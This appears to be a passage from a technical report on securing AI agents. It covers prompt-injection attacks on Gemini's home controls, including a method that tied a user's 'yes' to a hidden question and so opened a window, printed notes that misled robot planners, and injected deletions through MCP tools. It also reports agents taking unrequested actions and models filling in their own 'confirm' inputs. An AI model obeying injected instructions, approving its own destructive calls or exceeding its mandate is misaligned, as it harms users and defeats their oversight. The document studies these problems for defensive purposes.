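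Google has expanded other controls. In March 2026, it added voice commands for preheating an oven, according to the same release notes. Turning the oven off stops the heating but doesn't undo the damage if someone has left a plastic tray inside. In May, Google let automations respond to events that Gemini recognizes on a home camera, such as a delivery or a particular car in the driveway. Anyone who can walk up to the house can then influence what the camera records, so the camera is a source of untrusted data.

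The user's permission also expands over time, because connecting Google Home gives Gemini access to every home and device the account can control, including any added later. Someone who connected it to control lamps by voice might later buy a connected heater, which Gemini could then control without the user deciding to allow it. A safer design would require new permission when an added device could cause more serious harm.

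Blocking an action in one assistant doesn't necessarily block it in another. In the forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, started by ElPell, a user complained that they could no longer open a garage door from a watch. A Google representative explained that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed them, so the workaround removed the protection.

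### Google's response and the notification attack

Google added or strengthened several defenses after the 2025 report. It required explicit approval for risky operations, including device control and actions that cross between applications. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and said its defenses were in place for all users before the study became public.

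SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a later attack that gets around them. It starts with a message from an app such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. When the user asks Gemini's voice assistant to read new notifications, the attacker's message enters the conversation. Many more people can send someone a message than can add an event to their calendar.

Google's new protection initially worked. Gemini refused every time the researcher tried to make it open a window after an unrelated "yes" or "thanks". But it opened the window if it had first asked whether to do so and the user had said yes. SafeBreach inferred that the protection checked whether the user's reply made sense as permission, given Gemini's previous output.

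The researcher then made Gemini produce two questions. One was about opening the window, in a form the user could not hear or understand. The other was harmless, and the user answered "yes". The software applied that answer to the first question and opened the window. The same method put a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's messages.

Such a reply is not really approval, because the attacker's text controlled the question. For purchases, AP2 avoids this problem by having ordinary software show the details on a trusted screen. A home assistant could similarly show a fixed question, such as "Open the bedroom window?", on the user's phone. This is less convenient while driving, when people are most likely to rely on voice, but opening a window can usually wait.

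SafeBreach reported the attack on August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google sent the first research team its statement about the new defenses. Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attack. The short interval is evidence against the estimate that an expert would need several months and a cluster of processors to get past good defenses. It does not disprove the estimate, because Nassi and colleagues had scored a different combination of protections from the one Google used.

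The final fix, a better classifier, can recognize the known attack and similar ones, but an attacker can still control the question the user is answering. A rule that no reply in a tainted conversation can open a window would not depend on recognizing the attack.

### Commands from a television or a conversation

The OECD's AI incident monitor covers both Gemini attacks, in *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). Both entries describe demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on other people's homes. There is little evidence about how often an assistant in an ordinary home mistakes a television or a conversation for a command.

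*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a small start on the second problem, using scenes that researchers acted out and recorded. An assistant had to decide whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. The scenes included speech meant for another person, instructions on a screen, a yoga pose that resembled a fall, and a real fall. Of the 17 video clips, 14 called for no action and three for action.

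The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that respond to a wake word, a body position or written words. They recorded what the detectors would be expected to do, without running them.

| System | Unwanted actions, out of 14 | Necessary actions, out of 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model with minimal instructions | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
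| Three models in different roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| A rule that blocks everything | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |

The most accurate AI system did no better than a rule that never acts. All nine model configurations missed the real fall, and only one completed any of the three necessary actions. Transcripts made the vision model less safe, which the researchers attribute to transcription errors.

Choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model for each clip would have given 16 correct decisions out of 17, but the researchers had not built a system to make that choice. They suggest using a motion sensor to detect possible falls and a model to filter out false alarms.

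Only three clips called for action, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well these systems would perform in a real home. Blocking a sensitive action or waiting for approval is normally the cautious choice, but the fall shows an exception, because someone lying unconscious cannot approve an emergency call. For a tool that makes such calls, a developer has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from doing nothing.

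### Robots that read notes

Robots can encounter instructions on any object in view. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this with a fruit-sorting task. They photographed a real robot's workspace with a printed note on the table, then asked three models that process images and text to plan the robot's next move. The task was to put a fruit in the blue basket, and most of the notes were meant to change the basket or the item.

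The researchers used 20 misleading notes and one harmless one, with three versions of the user's command and three arrangements of the table. Ten trials of each combination on each model gave 5,670 trials. The percentages below show how often the model's plan matched the attacker's goal:

| Model | No defense | Told to ignore text in the scene | Second model call checks the plan | Text covered before planning |
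|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the harmless note nor the notes that looked like ordinary labels ever caused an error. Notes made to look like orders from an operator or a safety system caused errors in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini.

More detailed commands were not always safer. Notes meant to change the sorting rule never worked when the user only named a basket. When the user spelled out the whole rule, the notes worked in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. A precise request is therefore useful mainly when software outside the model enforces it, as PAuth does for payments.

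Covering all text stopped every attack, but a robot that sorts medicine has to read the labels. It would need a more selective defense, such as reading the label separately and accepting only the name of a known medicine.

The robot arm never carried out any of the plans, so the experiment did not test whether its controller would have stopped a dangerous movement. The researchers also ran each combination ten times with settings that make a model's answers nearly identical, so the repeats added little variety. All three models are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer robots.

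Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on a real robotic vehicle and on AI systems for driving, emergency drone landings and tracking objects from the air. They used a search to find effective wording for the signs, and their attack consistently outperformed earlier ones.

An instruction can also spread from one robot to another. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated several kitchen robots, with GPT-4o-mini planning for all of them. A single model call contained every robot's observations, so text that reached one robot could affect the others. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers added the malicious text directly to the robots' observations, so their results are an upper bound for attacks that depend on a camera reading a sign.

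One attack goal was to break a mug and an egg. This is irreversible, and it can make the original task impossible if the robot needed them, but the loss is small. The other was to open a microwave, put a knife inside and close the door. Each of those steps is easy to reverse and might look harmless by itself, so a check that rates one action at a time could approve them all. The software would have to keep track of where the knife is to recognize the danger before someone switches the microwave on.

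## Risk labels on MCP tools and who asks before a destructive call

When a host connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of tools and must decide which calls need the user's approval. The server can help by labeling each tool's risks, and it can also ask the user a question through the host. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of servers and hosts and found that in most of the combinations studied, a destructive tool could run by default without the server or the host asking the user.

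### Four hints and their defaults

MCP has included tool labels, which it calls annotations, since March 2025. They are optional. Apart from a display name there are four, and each is a yes-or-no value that the maintainers call a hint because nothing guarantees its accuracy. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol gave an example of what a host could do with each one:

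| Hint | What "true" means | Value if the label is missing | What a host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Warn the user before the call if true |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure if true |
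| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the result for untrusted content if true |

If a server provides no labels, the host should by default assume the worst about every tool, including that it is destructive. A label can therefore only make a tool look safer to a host that follows the defaults. The maintainers acknowledge that many servers have no labels and that hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

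The first three hints help a host decide what to do before a call. The open-world hint also matters afterward, because the result may contain text from strangers. In source-sink analysis, the hint marks the tool as a possible source of untrusted data. But "outside" can mean outside a company's network or outside a single computer, depending on where the server runs. The maintainers consider it safest to treat anything that counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of such data.

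### Labeling three tools

The household assistant's tools for searching the web, sending email and setting the thermostat could have these labels:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search web | True | Not relevant | Not relevant | True |
| Send email | False | Arguably false | False | True |
| Set thermostat | False | True | True | False |

If the connection fails during a call, the host can safely retry a call that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but retrying one that sends an email might send the message twice.

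The destructive hint is harder to apply. The Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# developers reserves "false" for tools that make only additive changes. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so "false" is a defensible label. Changing a thermostat setting replaces the old one, so the label should be "true". A host that relied on this hint would warn the user before changing the thermostat, which is easy to reverse, but not before sending an email, which can't be undone. Placing an order raises the same problem as sending an email.

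The email, the order and the thermostat all count as sensitive under NVIDIA's two-part test, so the destructive hint is a poor substitute for that test. The read-only hint is also incomplete, because a web search changes nothing but can still leak private data.

### Labels from servers the host does not trust

Labels can only make a tool look safer, so the developer of a malicious server has an incentive to provide false ones. For example, they could label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

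When the maintainers first discussed risk labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be useful if it were reliable, but wondered what a host could do with a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the display name. The maintainers compromised by calling the labels hints and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

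The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It doesn't specify how hosts should decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most hosts treat the user's decision to install a server as a sign of trust. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust them, but someone who installed a server from the internet may know nothing about its author.

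According to the maintainers, a host can use labels from trusted servers to run read-only tools without asking and to show a warning before a destructive call. It can also combine labels with other information, for instance by blocking open-world tools once the agent has read private data. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no host that displayed the labels in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

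According to the same post, labels do not help a model resist prompt injection, although the software around the model could use them to decide when to be stricter. Labels also do not enforce anything, so if a tool must not send data out, the developer needs network controls or a sandbox.

Labels also describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools, as in the lethal trifecta. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. An accurate label on the calendar tool would not have revealed what the code tool made possible.

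### Proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

By March 2026, contributors had proposed five additions to the labels or closely related features. The most ambitious, on trust and sensitivity, came from contributors at GitHub and OpenAI, who based it on gaps they had found while running MCP in their own products. It would extend the labels, which describe what a tool does, to cover the data the tool handles. FIDES needs this kind of information, and a host could use it to keep private data away from open-world tools.

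Another proposal, for "preflight checks", would let a host get information about a particular call before running it. This would suit a tool that controls both lamps and windows, because a single fixed label cannot describe both. Under either proposal, the information would come from the server, so hosts would still have to decide whether to trust it.

The maintainers suggested judging such proposals partly by whether a host would act differently because of the new label, and whether the label must be true to be useful. If it must be true, they think the rule belongs in software that can enforce it.

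An interest group formed in April to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four of the proposals as drafts, including trust and sensitivity labels and preflight checks. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification.

Progress since then has been slow. None of the four proposals is on a late-November list of those the Model Context Protocol had accepted or finished. They aren't among the priorities in the protocol's November 16 roadmap either, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer and need a stronger justification. The four also need a sponsor before their next formal review.

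The next version of the specification is due on March 30, 2027. Proposals for it must be final by mid-January, according to the Model Context Protocol's November post on its release schedule. The new labels will probably miss that deadline and have to wait for September 2027 or later. Until then, developers can put their own labels in a tool's metadata, but hosts from other companies won't recognize them.

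### Elicitation and the drop-database tool

Labels leave the decision to the host. A server that wants to be sure can put its own question to the user, using a feature called elicitation. As Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes it, the exchange works like this:

1. The host sends a tool call and states whether it can show questions to the user.
2. The server returns a question instead of a result, with a short form if it needs more information.
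3. The host shows the question and identifies the server that sent it.
4. The user accepts, declines or closes the question without answering.
5. The host sends the call again with the user's response, and the server acts on it.

The model has no part in the answer, so the user's acceptance can count as approval. But many hosts do not support elicitation, and a server that cannot reach the user must either go ahead with the call (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

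Yao and colleagues give the example of a database server in MCP's official registry. It has a tool that drops, or deletes, a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm if the host supports elicitation, and otherwise deletes the database without asking. The result therefore depends on the host, as their findings about four applications show:

| Host | Prompts before the call | Shows the server's question | The tool as written (fails open) | The same tool if it failed closed |
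|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | User is asked twice | User is asked twice |
| Crush | Yes | No | User is asked once, by the host | User approves, then the server refuses |
| Goose | No | Yes | User is asked once, by the server | User is asked once, by the server |
| Cline | No | No | Database is deleted with no question | Server refuses |

If the server fails closed, refusing a deletion when it cannot confirm the user's approval, it protects Cline's users but makes the tool useless in Crush, even for someone who has just approved the deletion. Each request names the application that sent it, but the server cannot detect whether that application asked the user.

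The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. Servers must handle a host's failure to process their question, but the specification doesn't define whether they should then proceed or refuse.

Developers have filled this gap with assumptions about what other developers' software will do. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to check destructive calls, but many hosts don't. A server for Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of computers, has rules for when to ask for confirmation. If elicitation, the MCP feature for asking the user, is unavailable, the server proceeds by default.

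### How the researchers classified 1,000 servers

The official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 that were public, active, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, they chose the 200 with the most stars, a rough sign of popularity, and 800 others at random. They read the code without running it.

A program with fixed rules found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using clues such as a verb like "delete" or "send" in the name. The researchers set aside 100 flagged tools that they had used to develop the program and sampled 366 of the rest. Two language models from different companies independently classified each sampled tool, and a third settled their disagreements. They classified 269 as destructive, meaning that some call to the tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite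 data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is close to NVIDIA's definition of a sensitive action, but leaves out changes that are easy to reverse, such as changing a thermostat setting.

Each destructive tool then went into one of five tiers, according to what its server does by default. The shares are estimates for all destructive tools in the eligible repositories:

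| Tier | What happens before the tool runs | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | The server requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | The server asks the user if the host can show the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

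A typical T2 tool has a "confirm" input that must be set to "true". This may make the model reconsider, but it isn't approval because the model sets the input itself.

Language models did most of the classification, so the researchers tested them. Two people labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models' tier for 58. In a separate test, the researchers edited the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools, left four unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models put every case in the correct tier.

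The models were less reliable at deciding what counts as destructive. The human reviewers were sure about 56 tools and disagreed with the models on five of them. The models had called these five destructive, but their actions were harmless or reversible, such as renaming a project. If the same error rate held across the whole sample, about 12% of the tools labelled destructive would lose that label.

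### Why the 90% figure holds up

The main result for servers, which combines the first two tiers, is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

The researchers had the models list every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the flagging program had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. The 90% estimate accounts for the missed tools, none of which asked the user. Leaving out any one of the repositories with missed tools changes the estimate only to between 87% and 91%.

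The division between T0 and T1 is much less certain. The interval for T0 runs from 43% to 88%, partly because some tools in the sample represent many others. Each randomly chosen repository represents 17,354 / 800 ≈ 21.7 repositories, and the researchers classified only some of its flagged tools, so one classified tool can represent between one and about 128 tools.

The estimate also gives every tool equal weight, however often people use it, so little-known servers have a large influence. However, flagged destructive tools in the 200 most popular repositories were more likely to have neither a label nor a confirmation (43%, compared with 34% in the others).

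Few servers use elicitation, so the researchers read the code of all 36 repositories that mentioned it. In 19 of them, a total of 168 destructive tools ask the user by default. If the host can't show the question, only 38 of these tools refuse to run. Another 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.

### What 41 hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

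| Default for an ordinary MCP tool call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides using the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Thirty-two of the 41 hosts have no approval step by default. The SDK makers deliberately leave approval to the developers who build applications with them. Seven of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option that is off by default, and five more let developers insert their own check before each call. A developer who assumes that the SDK already requests the user's approval will ship an agent that calls tools without it.

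The destructive label hardly mattered in these hosts, although the maintainers had described confirmation prompts as the most common use of labels. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, used it in a fixed rule. The other hosts either asked the user regardless of the label or had no approval step and ignored it. The read-only label had slightly more influence, since VS Code skips its prompt for tools that have it.

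Elicitation fares little better. Of the 32 hosts with no approval step, only six show a server's question to the user by default.

An earlier survey by Majeed and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite, found an approval step in 37.2% of MCP applications on GitHub. That is close to the 36% here (nine of 25 applications) in which the user, a rule or a model decides whether a call runs. The earlier survey recorded only whether the code contained an approval step, while the newer one also established what happens by default.

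### Combining the two sides

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. With the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval:

| What happens by default | Share of pairs with the 25 applications |
|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 31.9% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% |
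| The server asks another way, such as on a web page | 0.9% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% |
| The host's language model decides | 3.9% |
| The call runs with no approval step | 60.7% |

Servers contribute so little that the share of unapproved pairs is almost the same as the share of applications with no approval step, 64% (16 of 25). Including the SDKs raises the share of unapproved pairs to 74.9%.

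The figure therefore depends heavily on which hosts the researchers chose. They picked popular open-source projects and gave each one equal weight, so the figure is not the chance that a typical user's agent will act without asking. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%. That is almost the share we would expect if the seven had no unapproved pairs (60.7% × 25 / 32 = 47.4%). This suggests that these products almost always have an approval step, but the researchers relied on documentation because they could not check the code.

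The figures also describe default settings. A user can turn approval on, or choose "always allow" after the first prompt. The study doesn't measure whether users read the approval prompts.

### Injected deletions

To check that the code behaved as expected, the researchers built a small test server that stored notes. They made three versions of its deletion tool: one with only a destructive label, one with a confirmation input, and one that used elicitation and failed closed. The user asked the agent to delete a particular note.

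The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking when the tool had only a risk label. When the tool required confirmation, the model supplied it. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval prompt, and canceling it prevented the deletion. The results matched the code analysis except in opencode, where the version tested did not yet support elicitation.

The researchers then added an attack. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one of them, and the list contained an instruction to delete another note as well. They tried four styles of instruction on five low-cost models, using the same four SDKs. Each number below is the count of successful injected deletions in 80 runs:

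| Model | Destructive label only | Confirmation required, attack doesn't mention it | Confirmation required, attack mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four models carried out the injected deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while DeepSeek's model never tried to. The choice of SDK made little difference, with 105 to 126 deletions in 240 runs on each.

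On the server that had only a label, all 180 attempts by models to delete the second note succeeded. The confirmation input was slightly more effective. When the attack didn't mention that input, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded, and when it did, 172 of 175 succeeded.

DeepSeek's model is further evidence that such an input is a weak safeguard. In 135 of 160 runs, it confirmed the user's requested deletion in its first call, before the server asked for confirmation and without checking with the user. It resisted the attack because it ignored the injected instruction, not because the confirmation made it stop.

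Stronger models would probably attempt fewer injected deletions, so the total of 479 is a poor guide to how the best agents of late 2026 would behave. The results for the label and the confirmation input apply more generally, because they show what happens once a model attempts a destructive call, whether because of an attack or its own mistake.

### Three remedies and their costs

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the same pairs. These are the results for the 25 applications:

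| Change | Destructive tool runs with no approval | Server refuses because it can't ask | User is asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool's labels say it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Supporting elicitation in every host would barely help because few tools use it. If every destructive tool failed closed, none would run without approval, but most would stop working in most applications. Across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had just approved in 14.4% of pairs, as in the Crush example.

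The most effective change is for hosts to follow MCP's defaults and ask about every tool that isn't labeled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining 5.4% of pairs involve tools that have one of those labels but that the researchers judged destructive. The researchers describe these labels as wrong, but some may have been applied in good faith, because the study counts sending a message as destructive and MCP's definition arguably does not. Hosts could catch many of these tools by skipping the prompt only for tools labeled read-only, though users would then see more prompts.

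The 5.4% is also somewhat too low, because it covers only tools that the flagging program found. With the missed tools included, the share for all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%, which would still be a large improvement on the current 77.3%, measured on the same basis.

The drawback is that applications would ask many needless questions. The share of pairs in which an application asks about a non-destructive tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures cover the 97 tools in the sample that looked destructive but weren't. They exclude ordinary reading tools, which would also trigger prompts if their authors hadn't labeled them. Many users would probably start approving prompts by reflex.

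Server authors could easily reduce these prompts by labeling their harmless tools. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers already ask them to mark tools that only read, only add things or stay within a closed system.

Yao and colleagues also suggest changing the specification to let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then fail closed only with hosts that don't make this declaration, which would solve the problem in the Crush example. The Model Context Protocol's roadmap lists a related idea, a way to prove that a person is present, but only as a subject under discussion. Such proof would distinguish an interactive application from an agent running by itself, but it wouldn't show that the person had approved a particular call.

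The researchers advise application developers to set up approval in the application rather than rely on the server. The maintainers have taken a similar approach in a draft extension for transferring files, which the Model Context Protocol blog described on November 10. Under the draft, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent.

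All these calculations assume that servers are honest. If hosts skipped the prompt for every tool labeled read-only, the author of a malicious server could avoid approval with a single false label. Under MCP's rules, a host should ignore reassuring labels from servers it has no reason to trust. It then has to ask about every tool they offer or use a classifier to judge the tools.

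## Sorting tools by their consequences

A host that doesn't trust a server's risk labels can have a language model read each tool's description and judge what the tool does. Yan (2026) built such a classifier in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A separate trial tested whether people outside the software industry could control an agent with rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. People who set rules in advance let more unrequested actions through than people who approved actions one at a time.

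### Three labels for each tool

Yan's classifier gives each tool three kinds of label:

- **Action type** covers what the tool can do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend, run code, control something physical or handle credentials. A tool can have several action types.
- **Data sensitivity** covers whether the tool handles health, identity, financial or location data, or personal communications.
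- **Externality** covers whether the tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

Three of the household assistant's tools would have these labels:

| Tool | Action type | Data sensitivity | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank balance | Read | Financial | User's own environment only |
| Send email | Send | Personal communications | Other people |
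| Set thermostat | Physical control, modify | None of the listed types | Physical world |

Checking a bank balance was a hard case for NVIDIA's two-part test, which doesn't make clear whether reading counts as a sensitive action. Yan avoids this problem by labeling the action and the data separately, so a user can restrict access to financial data without restricting every tool that reads data.

For the trial, Yan reduced the labels to four easily understood categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The bank tool and email tool each fit one of these, but the thermostat fits none. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically in the trial, so a household assistant would need a fifth category for physical changes.

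### How accurate the classifier is

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 for testing, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Three people independently labeled all 120 using only each tool's name, description and input format, the same information the classifier reads. Their labels agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

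The classifier was Claude Sonnet 5 with written definitions of the labels. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve its instructions and the other 100 to test it. On those 100 tools, the model's labels matched the people's exact set of action types for 69.0% and their main action for 90.0%. The labels for data sensitivity matched for 77.8%, and those for externality matched for 86.9%.

Simpler methods did worse on action types. These results cover all 120 tools, including the 20 that Yan used to improve the instructions:

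| Method | Exact set of action types | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Matching keywords such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin permissions | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The exact score matters because a rule can depend on a tool's secondary action. Suppose a tool reads a file and can also email it. If the classifier labels the tool only as "read", a rule against sending will not apply.

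Labeling a dangerous tool as harmless is the more serious error, because the user's rules may then not apply to the tool. The opposite error usually causes only an unnecessary prompt or block. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each action type and found that the classifier's errors let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Referral helps only when the model reports low confidence, which it did for just three of the 120 tools.

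The classifier can also label the same tool differently from one run to another. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and it gave five of them varying action types. It gave ten clear cases the same labels every time. The software stores each tool's labels after classifying it, which keeps them consistent but can also preserve a mistake.

Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which a dishonest server author could write as easily as false MCP hints. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

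### What a label cannot tell about a call

The classifier labels a tool when the host first receives the list of tools, before the agent has called any of them. The labels therefore describe what the tool can do but not what a particular call will do. A database tool that accepts any command has the same labels whether the agent looks up one record or deletes them all.

One approval rule for the whole tool would be too strict for some calls or too loose for others, as with Google's tool for lamps and windows. A developer can instead use the labels only to decide which calls need a closer look, then have ordinary software check the recipient, the amount or the temperature, much as AP2 and PAuth check the details of a payment.

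### The trial

In August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands and travel. The trial did not use the live classifier, so the classifier's mistakes could not affect the results.

Everyone saw the same 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and messaging a roommate. The other seven were overreach, including buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. The assistant proposed these actions on its own initiative, with no attacker involved.

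Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving each action:** The user allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** A model had judged each action in advance. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** Before the day began, the user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories.

| Result | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
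|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

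Most requested actions went ahead under all three designs, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do it by refusing everything.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts. People spent an average of about 31 seconds setting the rules and about 98 seconds answering the prompts. The total was slightly less than the time needed to approve every action, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a saving. Yan expects the benefit to grow with longer use, because people would set the rules only once.

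### Why standing rules blocked less

The 35 people in this group set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Only 26 settled anything in advance, with 10 "allow" and 16 "never". The group's 245 overreach actions (seven per person) turned out as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
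| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 did so because the user had approved them. The "allow" rules accounted for only 15.

People who approved each action received a prompt for every overreach action but approved only 40.3% of these prompts, compared with 46.1% under automated review and 66.8% under standing rules. The large number of "ask" rules therefore does not fully explain the result. If the standing-rules group had also approved 40.3%, about 95 of its 245 overreach actions (39%) would have run, almost the same share as in the group that approved each action.

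Part of the gap could come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private data would probably have denied those requests, but they didn't receive them. But when every overreach action is counted, including those that ran or stopped automatically, 60% still ran under standing rules, which suggests that the missing prompts explain only a small part of the difference.

Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so any explanation is a guess. They may have felt that setting the rules had already taken care of safety, or assumed that a prompt meant the rules allowed the action.

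The variety of actions within each category helps explain why so many people chose "ask". The spending category covered both the airport ride, which the user had requested, and the lounge pass, which the user had not. Either "allow" or "never" would have treated both purchases the same way. Before the trial, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases they gave different answers, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule.

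But people also chose "ask" when a firm rule would have worked better. Both actions that involved private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". People couldn't have known what the assistant would try to read, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

### What a scripted day can show

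Approval rates varied widely between the seven overreach actions:

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
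| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Approving overreach may not always be a mistake. Most people in every group approved the airport call, probably because it seemed helpful. Someone who reads a clear description of an action and agrees to it has authorized it, even if it was not part of the original request. This is a failure of protection under the trial's main measure, but many users would not consider it one.

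Approvals of actions that people had earlier rejected are better evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had said before the trial that an assistant should never do something, then received a prompt to approve a matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 cases. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or paid less attention than they would have with their own bank account.

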